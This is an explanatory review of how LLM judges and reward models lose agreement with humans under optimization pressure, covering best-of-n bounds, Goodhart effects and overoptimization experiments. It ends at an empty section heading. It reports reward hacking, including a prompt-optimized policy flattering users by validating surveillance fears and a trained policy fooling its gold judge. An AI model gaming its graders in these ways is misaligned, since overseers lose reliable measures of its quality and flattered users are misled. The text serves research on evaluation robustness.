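# Does an automated grader still agree with humans after outputs are optimized against it?

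## How a judge is validated, and what optimization changes

An LLM judge, or automated grader, is a language model that scores other models' outputs, compares them, or decides whether they pass. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended tasks such as writing stories or giving advice. Judges are cheap enough that the same one can rank systems on a benchmark, provide the reward for training another model, choose among drafts, and decide when an agent can stop revising.

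Trust in a judge usually rests on human agreement, meaning how often or how closely its verdicts match those of human raters on the same outputs. Evaluators measure agreement on a sample of outputs from existing models, and people then cite the figure for the judge in general, although it describes only that sample. Optimizing against the judge makes high-scoring outputs more common, which changes what the judge has to grade. A judge with 95% agreement on the old outputs may have much less, or more, on the new ones.

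### Formats

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort judges by the type of answer the prompt asks for. A pointwise judge sees one output and returns a number, such as a helpfulness score from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, or sometimes can call a tie. Other prompts ask a yes-or-no question. With a rubric, the judge answers such a question for each criterion in a weighted list, and the weighted sum is the score. A judge that checks criteria or correctness is also called a verifier. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, compared judge and human verdicts on 875 individual criteria from 48 tasks.

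Pairwise judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. In an early test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time when the positions were swapped, so careful users run each pair in both orders. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem but can miss small differences between two good answers. It also scales better, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

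### Validation against human labels

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the swap test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that started the practice. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. On first-turn votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

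Human–human agreement, called the human ceiling, is how much human raters agree with one another on those outputs. It is the reference point for the judge's agreement with humans. A judge can score slightly above the ceiling without being fundamentally better than people, because individual raters are noisy, and a judge that tracks the majority view will match a random rater more often than another random rater does.

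Most validation since then repeats these steps. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, five experts labeled 135 outputs, and the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, within the range of the experts' own agreement. That supports using the judges on similar outputs. The same comparison supports less when agreement between humans is low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured whether models give in to pressure from a user, and on the 30 items that two humans both labeled, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.395. The judge's agreement of 0.405 to 0.469 is "human level", but the humans themselves often disagreed on the label.

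Agreement also depends on which humans rate the outputs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers on the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the panel's at about 0.62, so the crowd ratings were not noise, but the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A drop in agreement after optimization therefore means little if the second measurement used a different kind of rater.

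### Percent agreement, kappa and biased scores

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which judge and human give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

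If humans call 90 of 100 answers good and 10 bad, and the judge passes all 90 good answers and 8 of the bad ones, percent agreement is 92%. The judge passes 98 answers, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or about 0.31. The false-accept rate, the share of human-labeled bad answers that the judge passes, is 80%. If the answers were instead half good and half bad, and the judge made four errors on each half, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

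The example also shows that a judge's score can be biased even when its agreement with humans is high. Humans rated 90% of the system's outputs good, while the judge rated 98% good, because all eight of its errors were bad outputs that it rated good. If it had made four errors in each direction, its score would have matched the humans' at the same percent agreement.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, observed this in a deliberately easy setting. They used 400 trivia questions with reference answers, nine source models (the models that produced the answers) and thirteen judges, made up of eleven language models and two string-matching rules. Human raters matched their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. To correct for chance agreement, the study used Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but assumes that both raters have the same distribution of verdicts.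 Llama-3 8B agreed with humans on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59, and its scores averaged about 13 points above the human scores. The bias can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Llama-3.1 8B came within about 4 points of the human score for eight of the nine source models, but scored the ninth, a chat version of Llama-2 13B, 14 points too high.

A crude rule that accepts any answer containing the reference string had a pi of 0.64 but still ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did, because it was too strict with all of them. This may be enough for a leaderboard, but it is a worse sign for training, since a policy (a model in training to earn a higher score) can learn to exploit whatever the rule overlooks.

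Agreement also varies by task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models label the items in JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with existing human labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following items to −0.24, which is worse than chance, on a set of conversations rated for safety. The human ceiling on the safety set was only 0.27. All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is mostly what judges grade. They also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, the reverse of what Narayanan found, but the JUDGE-BENCH comparison averages over different datasets, while Narayanan's two panels rated the same summaries.

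More recent judges are stronger, but their performance still depends on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. On JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 and GPT-4o only 0.309, though GPT-4o's raw agreement of 66.7% looks better. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

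### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is any process that makes high-scoring outputs more common. The proxy score is the score that this process raises, here the judge's. Human labels, a known correct answer or a stronger judge can provide a reference score to check it against. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs that scored above the average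 more likely and those below it less likely.

Only relative scores count, so a judge error that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount cancels out. But if four outputs get 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last one ends up 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, exactly as it would with a score of 10. A slight but consistent preference for, say, confident closing sentences therefore determines the whole direction of training when the scores in a group are otherwise equal.

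Best-of-n samples n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Even without any distribution shift, ordinary validation can be a poor guide to how well the judge makes this choice. Agreement over a mixture of prompts may come largely from telling easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help the judge choose among several answers to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge with an overall correlation of 0.70 that recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain from selection.

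In a rewriting loop, a model revises its output in response to the judge's verdict or critique, often until the judge passes it. A single rewrite can expose a weakness in the judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time.

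Prompt search changes a model's instructions rather than its weights or drafts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applies GEPA, a method in which a language model reads the results of earlier system prompts and proposes better ones. In a task that rewarded selective flattery, one resulting prompt included an instruction to validate users' worries about surveillance as "real, credible threats". Reinforcement learning can instil the same habit, but it encodes the habit in the weights, where people can't simply read it.

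KL divergence measures how far any of these processes has moved the distribution of outputs. It is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is now than it was at the start. It is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

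### A rare pattern that becomes common

Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 95% of ordinary outputs but on only 10% of outputs with some rare pattern, such as a confident citation of a nonexistent source. If 1% of outputs have the pattern, overall agreement is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10%, or 94.2%. A validation sample of 200 outputs would contain about two with the pattern, and the judge's errors on them would look like its ordinary errors.

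Next, the pattern becomes more common. To show the effect on scores as well, we assume that half of the ordinary outputs are good and that every output with the pattern is bad.

| Share with the pattern | Human agreement | Outputs the judge passes | Outputs humans call good | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.2% | 50.4% | 49.5% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 61.7% |
| 80% | 27.0% | 82.0% | 10.0% | 80.6% |

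The judge's accuracy on each kind of output is the same in every row, but the proxy score rises from 50% to 82% while the true share of good outputs falls to a tenth.

The judge passes 90% of outputs with the pattern and 50% of ordinary outputs, so anything that selects for passes also selects for the pattern. If the judge also ranks outputs with the pattern above all others, best-of-16 raises their share from 1% to about 15%, and best-of-100 raises it to about 63%, which lowers agreement to 41%. Raising the share from 1% to 50% corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), provided nothing else about the outputs changes.

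Real judges have blind spots of this kind. In the trivia study, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong entity but only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers. Thakur and colleagues also tested the judges with dummy answers. Llama-2 70B, whose agreement with humans was otherwise fairly high, marked a significant number of them correct when the answer to every question was "Yes" or "Sure". On JUDGE-BENCH's adversarial instruction-following items, where the worse response has surface appeal, GPT-4o's kappa dropped from 0.84 to 0.58 and Mixtral-8x22B's from 0.72 to 0.20. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of language models agreed with the human majority on about 95% of sentence pairs in a grammar benchmark but caught only about a tenth of the problem pairs it was meant to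 find. Those pairs made up 5.5% of the total, too few to lower the overall agreement much.

Optimization can raise or lower agreement. It raises agreement if it removes the outputs on which the judge errs, such as the incomplete answers. By this arithmetic, agreement is not a fixed property of the judge.

A statistical correction does not get around the problem by itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the relation between the judge's expected pass rate p and the true share of good outputs θ:

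p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) θ + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the judge's chance of passing a good output and q₀ its chance of rejecting a bad one. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a system with 50% good outputs has a pass rate of 60%, and one with 90% good outputs has a pass rate of 84%. Estimates of q₁ and q₀ from human labels let one solve for θ. This correction still works when the share of bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It fails when the bad outputs become bad in a new way. In the table, applying the first row's q₀ (93%) to the last row would "correct" the 82% pass rate to 85%, when only 10% of the outputs are good.

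### This judge, a similar judge, or none

Evidence about judges under pressure mixes cases that have different mechanisms, and it helps to know which one a given experiment belongs to.

When a process optimizes outputs against the same judge that later grades them, the judge's errors determine which outputs the process keeps. The table above covers this case, where we have the most reason to expect the judge's agreement with humans to fall.

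When outputs are optimized against a judge similar to the grading judge, the loss of agreement with humans depends on how far the two judges share errors. If the training judge overrates fake citations and the grading judge does not, the grading judge will correctly reject the new outputs, and its agreement with humans need not fall. Two judges from one model family, or two models given the same rubric and prompt, may well overrate the same things, so the second is a weaker check than a judge with different errors would be.

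Agreement between a judge and humans can shift on newer models' outputs even if those models were not optimized against any known judge, because the outputs are different. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a group of strong, similar models is harder to judge than the mixed group of 2023, even without reward hacking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying error rates measured once to many models needs a justification and cannot be the default. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a new model has been optimized against a judge, since developers seldom disclose which judges they used in training. A commercial model that appears not to have been may have trained for months on rewards from a model closely related to the judge that now grades it.

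## What theory says about agreement under selection

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and agrees with humans on a share *a* of a model's ordinary outputs. If the judge and humans agree on all *n* independent samples, which happens with probability *a*ⁿ, they also agree on the one that best-of-*n* keeps. Agreement on selected outputs is therefore at least *a*ⁿ. If agreement on ordinary outputs is 95%, this guarantees 81% at *n* = 4, 44% at *n* = 16 and 4% at *n* = 64. Any better guarantee needs an assumption about which outputs the judge gets wrong and how it scores them.

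### The best-of-n bound

The costly disagreements are bad outputs that the judge accepts. Let e be their share of all starting outputs. (If half the outputs are bad and the false-accept rate is 4%, e is 2%.) The chance that n samples contain no such output is (1 − e)ⁿ, so

P(selected output is a false accept) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 2%, the bound is 28% at n = 16 and 73% at n = 64.

Selection reaches the bound when the judge's errors get the top scores, because best-of-n then returns a false accept whenever the sample contains one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of this kind. A prompt has three possible answers. Two of them have a probability of 49% each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and the lowest quality, 0.4, but scores 0.64. Over the starting outputs, score and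 quality correlate at 0.88, which would pass for a good validation result. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives:

| n | Chance of selecting the rare bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The score keeps rising, while quality peaks early and ends well below that of a random draw.

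For many judges the bound is far too pessimistic. If half the outputs are good and all of them outscore the false accepts, best-of-16 returns a false accept only when all 16 samples are bad, which happens less than once in 65,000 tries. The bound is also loose if the errors cluster in a few prompts. If the 2% of outputs that are false accepts are all the answers to 2% of the prompts, choosing among answers to the same prompt leaves the false-accept rate at 2%.

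A judge that only passes or fails outputs, with a random choice among the passes, is another mild case. Let p be the share of good outputs, T the judge's chance of passing a good one and F its chance of passing a bad one. As n grows, the chance that the selected output is good approaches a ceiling, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives as

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With p = 50%, T = 90% and F = 4%, e is again 2%, but 96% of accepted outputs are good, however many samples one draws. On a hard prompt where only 5% of outputs are good, that share falls to 54% with the same judge. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern on two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests. Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, so resampling a weak model until its code passed could never match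 a sufficiently strong model's first attempt.

Taking the majority verdict from several calls to the judge doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling, because voting averages out random errors but makes systematic ones occur every time. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of answers are correct, and the judge passes the same nine in ten of them on every call. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass on three calls out of four, and the rest on one call in twenty. A single call gives a ceiling of 56%. With many calls, the majority vote always passes the first group of wrong answers, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

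### Only the top scores matter

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe exactly which part of a judge's behavior best-of-n depends on. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the quality of outputs that outscore 99% of the others. The highest of n independent quantiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the expected quality of the selected output is therefore

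V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

At n = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. Ordinary validation averages over the whole range of scores, so it can miss a defect in that top 1%. The formula implies that quality can fall with n only if Q decreases somewhere, and that rescaling the scores has no effect as long as their order stays the same.

Gui and colleagues use this to derive a related error bound. If two judges have the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible quality. A defect in the top thousandth of scores can therefore change the result by at most about 1.6% of that range at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. Testing a judge at small n doesn't show that it will work at larger n.

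For numerical scores, we can also bound the judge's average squared error. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so this error is at most n times its value on the starting outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this idea to bound how far quality falls short of a good comparison policy, provided the starting model already produces good answers often enough. With a well-chosen n, the shortfall is at most proportional to the two-thirds power of the judge's root-mean-square error, and best-of-n can't do better in the worst case. Cutting that error tenfold therefore lowers the bound by a factor of less than five.

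### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

If no two outputs tie, an output at quantile u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the starting distribution:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 3.2 nats at n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The bound is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-answer example, the true values are 1.0 nats at n = 16 and 2.4 nats at n = 64.

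A training run and a best-of-n run at equal KL divergence are not equally safe, because KL alone is a poor guide to how exposed the outputs are to the judge's errors. If one kind of error affects 2% of outputs before optimization, best-of-16 can raise that share to at most 28%. A policy trained to the same KL, 1.8 nats, could raise it to 63% if all of its divergence went toward that one error. At 3.2 nats, the limits are 73% for best-of-n and 90% for the trained policy.

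### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

The regressional effect arises when the score is true quality plus independent noise. The highest-scoring outputs then tend to have both high quality and favorable noise, so their scores overstate their quality. If quality and noise are normal with equal variance, best-of-16 selection raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations of quality, and half of that increase is a real gain in quality. More selection still improves the outputs, and the overstatement is predictable enough to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat and gives Bayes' rule as the remedy.

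Measured agreement still falls, even though the judge has not become less accurate and nobody has hacked it. In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.48 over the selected ones, because selection narrows the range of scores without reducing the noise. When a judge is revalidated on selected outputs, a lower correlation therefore does not by itself show that the judge has failed.

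In the extremal effect, optimization moves to outputs where the old relationship no longer holds. A judge may have learned that detailed answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of answers ten times as long. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples from measuring wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation. We can use old labels to estimate how large the noise is, but not to learn what happens in a region without labels.

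Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score outputs) may learn to reward length, and optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. This matters when comparing optimization methods, because picking the longest of several ordinary drafts may still favor the informative ones, whereas telling a model to lengthen a draft breaks the link between length and informativeness.

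In the adversarial case, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, for instance by choosing outputs based on how it expects the judge to score them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this case out because its models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that its results might not extend to stronger models.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether error alone can make selection fail depends on how often the error is extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

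Their central theorem is about the KL penalty used in training. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof constructs such a policy by slightly raising the probability of extremely high scores. For example, suppose the scores follow P(U > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. Raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Raising the share that score above a million to one in a million adds the same 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the share above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

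Such a policy is almost identical to the starting one, so if true quality is light-tailed, average quality can hardly have improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. The researchers consider it more likely that score and divergence would grow together under an ordinary fixed penalty.

If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U is continuous, then the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it, the result depends on the tail of the error. With normal errors, selected quality approaches the maximum as n grows. With exponential tails it levels off somewhere above the average of unselected outputs, and with heavy tails it eventually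 returns to that average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality has.

The weak assumption here is that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one unit of average quality and is zero elsewhere. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every quality level, but the most extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for them ends up no better than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove a general version. When errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level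 with the largest spread. If the judge is noisiest on bad outputs, enough selection does worse than a random draw. One simulated judge failed this way despite a rank accuracy of 0.83.

An LLM judge's score from 1 to 10 can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and a bounded score rules out the theorem's runaway averages. The other failures can still occur, since every score in the three-answer example lies between 0 and 1. Mapping an unbounded score to a bounded range doesn't change which output best-of-n selects, as long as the mapping preserves the order. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also applies "heavy tail" to bounded scores, but uses it to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum.

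*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses heavy tails by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making any single output many times likelier. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores (though not power laws), capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise. The paper also shows that best-of-n is milder than KL-penalized training, because its average score can grow only as a power of log n. In an experiment with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty but stayed much steadier under Rényi penalties.

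### A proxy that correlates only at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking only for proxies that pass the usual validation step. A proxy passes if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, here the model before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation that justified the proxy has then broken down on the new policy's behavior. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

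The threshold is lenient. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 doesn't count as hacking because quality is still slightly above its starting value, even though it has fallen far from its peak at smaller n. Best-of-64 does count. The definition also distinguishes hacking from a loss of agreement, which selection on noise can cause even while the outputs improve.

From the correlation alone, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true gain:

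(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over outputs from the new policy, minus 1. The bound assumes nothing about tails or independence, but it requires every output of the new policy to have been possible under the base policy. It can be nearly exact. In the three-answer example, it gives a gain of at least 0.019 at n = 16, where the actual gain is 0.019, and a loss of at most 0.22 at n = 64, where the actual loss is 0.21.

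For best-of-n without ties, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 7.3 at n = 16 and 31 at n = 64. It grows roughly in proportion to n, while KL grows only with log n. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the bound guarantees a true gain when r is above 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16, and 0.91 for best-of-64. The correlation r must be computed among answers to the same prompt, not pooled over easy and hard prompts.

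The bound leads directly to a training objective of maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²), so a better judge needs a weaker penalty. For an agent that acts over many steps, χ² has to compare both the situations the agent ends up in and its choices in them, because small changes at every step can add up to very different results. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing the choices alone gives the same result.

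Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the reference. The base policy scored 16.4 on the reference, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best χ² penalty 16.9, so in this test having some penalty mattered far more than which one. Both results use the penalty strength that scored best on the reference, which a developer without a reference score couldn't identify. They didn't train on the larger model to get an upper limit, because enough optimization could hack that model too.

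### What theory leaves to measurement

All these results assume that certain properties of the judge's errors are known. The simplest is the error rate e, which labels on ordinary outputs estimate only loosely. If a validation sample of 200 outputs contains no false accepts, e could still be 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and the bound at n = 64 is then 62%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 3,700 labels without a single false accept. Worst-case guarantees therefore require too many labels to be practical, which is a reason to label the optimized outputs themselves.

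The tails of the score distribution also need to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. Gui and colleagues tested the top scores directly on tasks with known correct answers, with 32 samples per prompt. In six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average. This result is reassuring about moderate selection, but it comes from learned reward models, and a prompted LLM judge may fail in different places.

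Finally, a grader's error does harm only if the policy can find outputs that trigger it. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that one reward model overrated, but the best they found was so improbable that sampling would never produce it. Using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Training can reach outputs that sampling can't, because each update changes what the model produces next. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this for a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer. The share of errors among accepted outputs can grow when the updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. This could happen if, for example, correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones and accepted errors sound more confident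 still. As that share grows, accepted errors contribute more to each update, which can speed up the growth. Whether the growth starts depends on how the policy generalizes.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a training record containing only prompts, outputs, verdicts and the policy's parameters has the same distribution whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are errors. No monitor that uses this record alone can tell the two cases apart, however detailed the logs are, so detecting the errors requires correctness labels from another source.

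## Experiments in which the true score is known

Human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of a training run, so several groups have built experiments in which every output automatically gets a reference score. They use a large model in place of human labelers, add an error of known size to a judge, or use problems whose answers a program can check.

### A reward model that plays the human

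The first large experiment of this kind appeared in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. The paper treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

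The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's average score to zero. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α describes how much the outputs gain at first, and β describes how fast that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers tried alternatives and these fitted or extrapolated worse. The first formula passed a stricter test, because the researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

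The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a proxy's peak comes at 1 nat, the best n is about six, and by 147 samples selection no longer helps. If the peak comes at 4 nats, the best n is about 147 and the break-even point is about 24 million samples, far beyond ordinary use. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, which a policy can reach with more training steps and no extra samples per answer.

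Larger proxies gave higher peaks in the true score. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, and the improvement came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same ones made no difference. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons also seemed about equally robust, whatever their mix of size and data. The researchers call this evidence weak, but it is the most favorable result here for ordinary validation, because it means a test on unoptimized outputs could predict how well a proxy holds up under optimization.

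A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy had less to gain from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The researchers also calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during optimization. If every new proxy behaves like the first and the distances add up, the gold score gains an extra βd log k, which moves the peak k times as far out.

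The curves show average scores, so we can't infer from a falling average how often the proxy and gold model still prefer the same answer. The gold model can also be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The paper names the gold model's fallibility as its main limitation, because errors that the gold model makes alone or shares with the proxy don't appear in the curves. The problem can be severe with LLM judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one trained policy learned to fool the gold judge itself.

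The curves have nevertheless held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled a gap in the original work, which had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They also derive a ceiling on the gold score that any policy can gain from M comparisons within a KL divergence of K:

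gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The proof is for gold scores that are normally distributed and independent. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The KL divergence beyond which more optimization can't raise the ceiling also increases, from 7 to 13 nats.

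The measured peaks grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted nearly as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root). Aouad and colleagues found each peak by using the gold score to choose n, but a developer wouldn't have that score.

### Random errors and persistent errors

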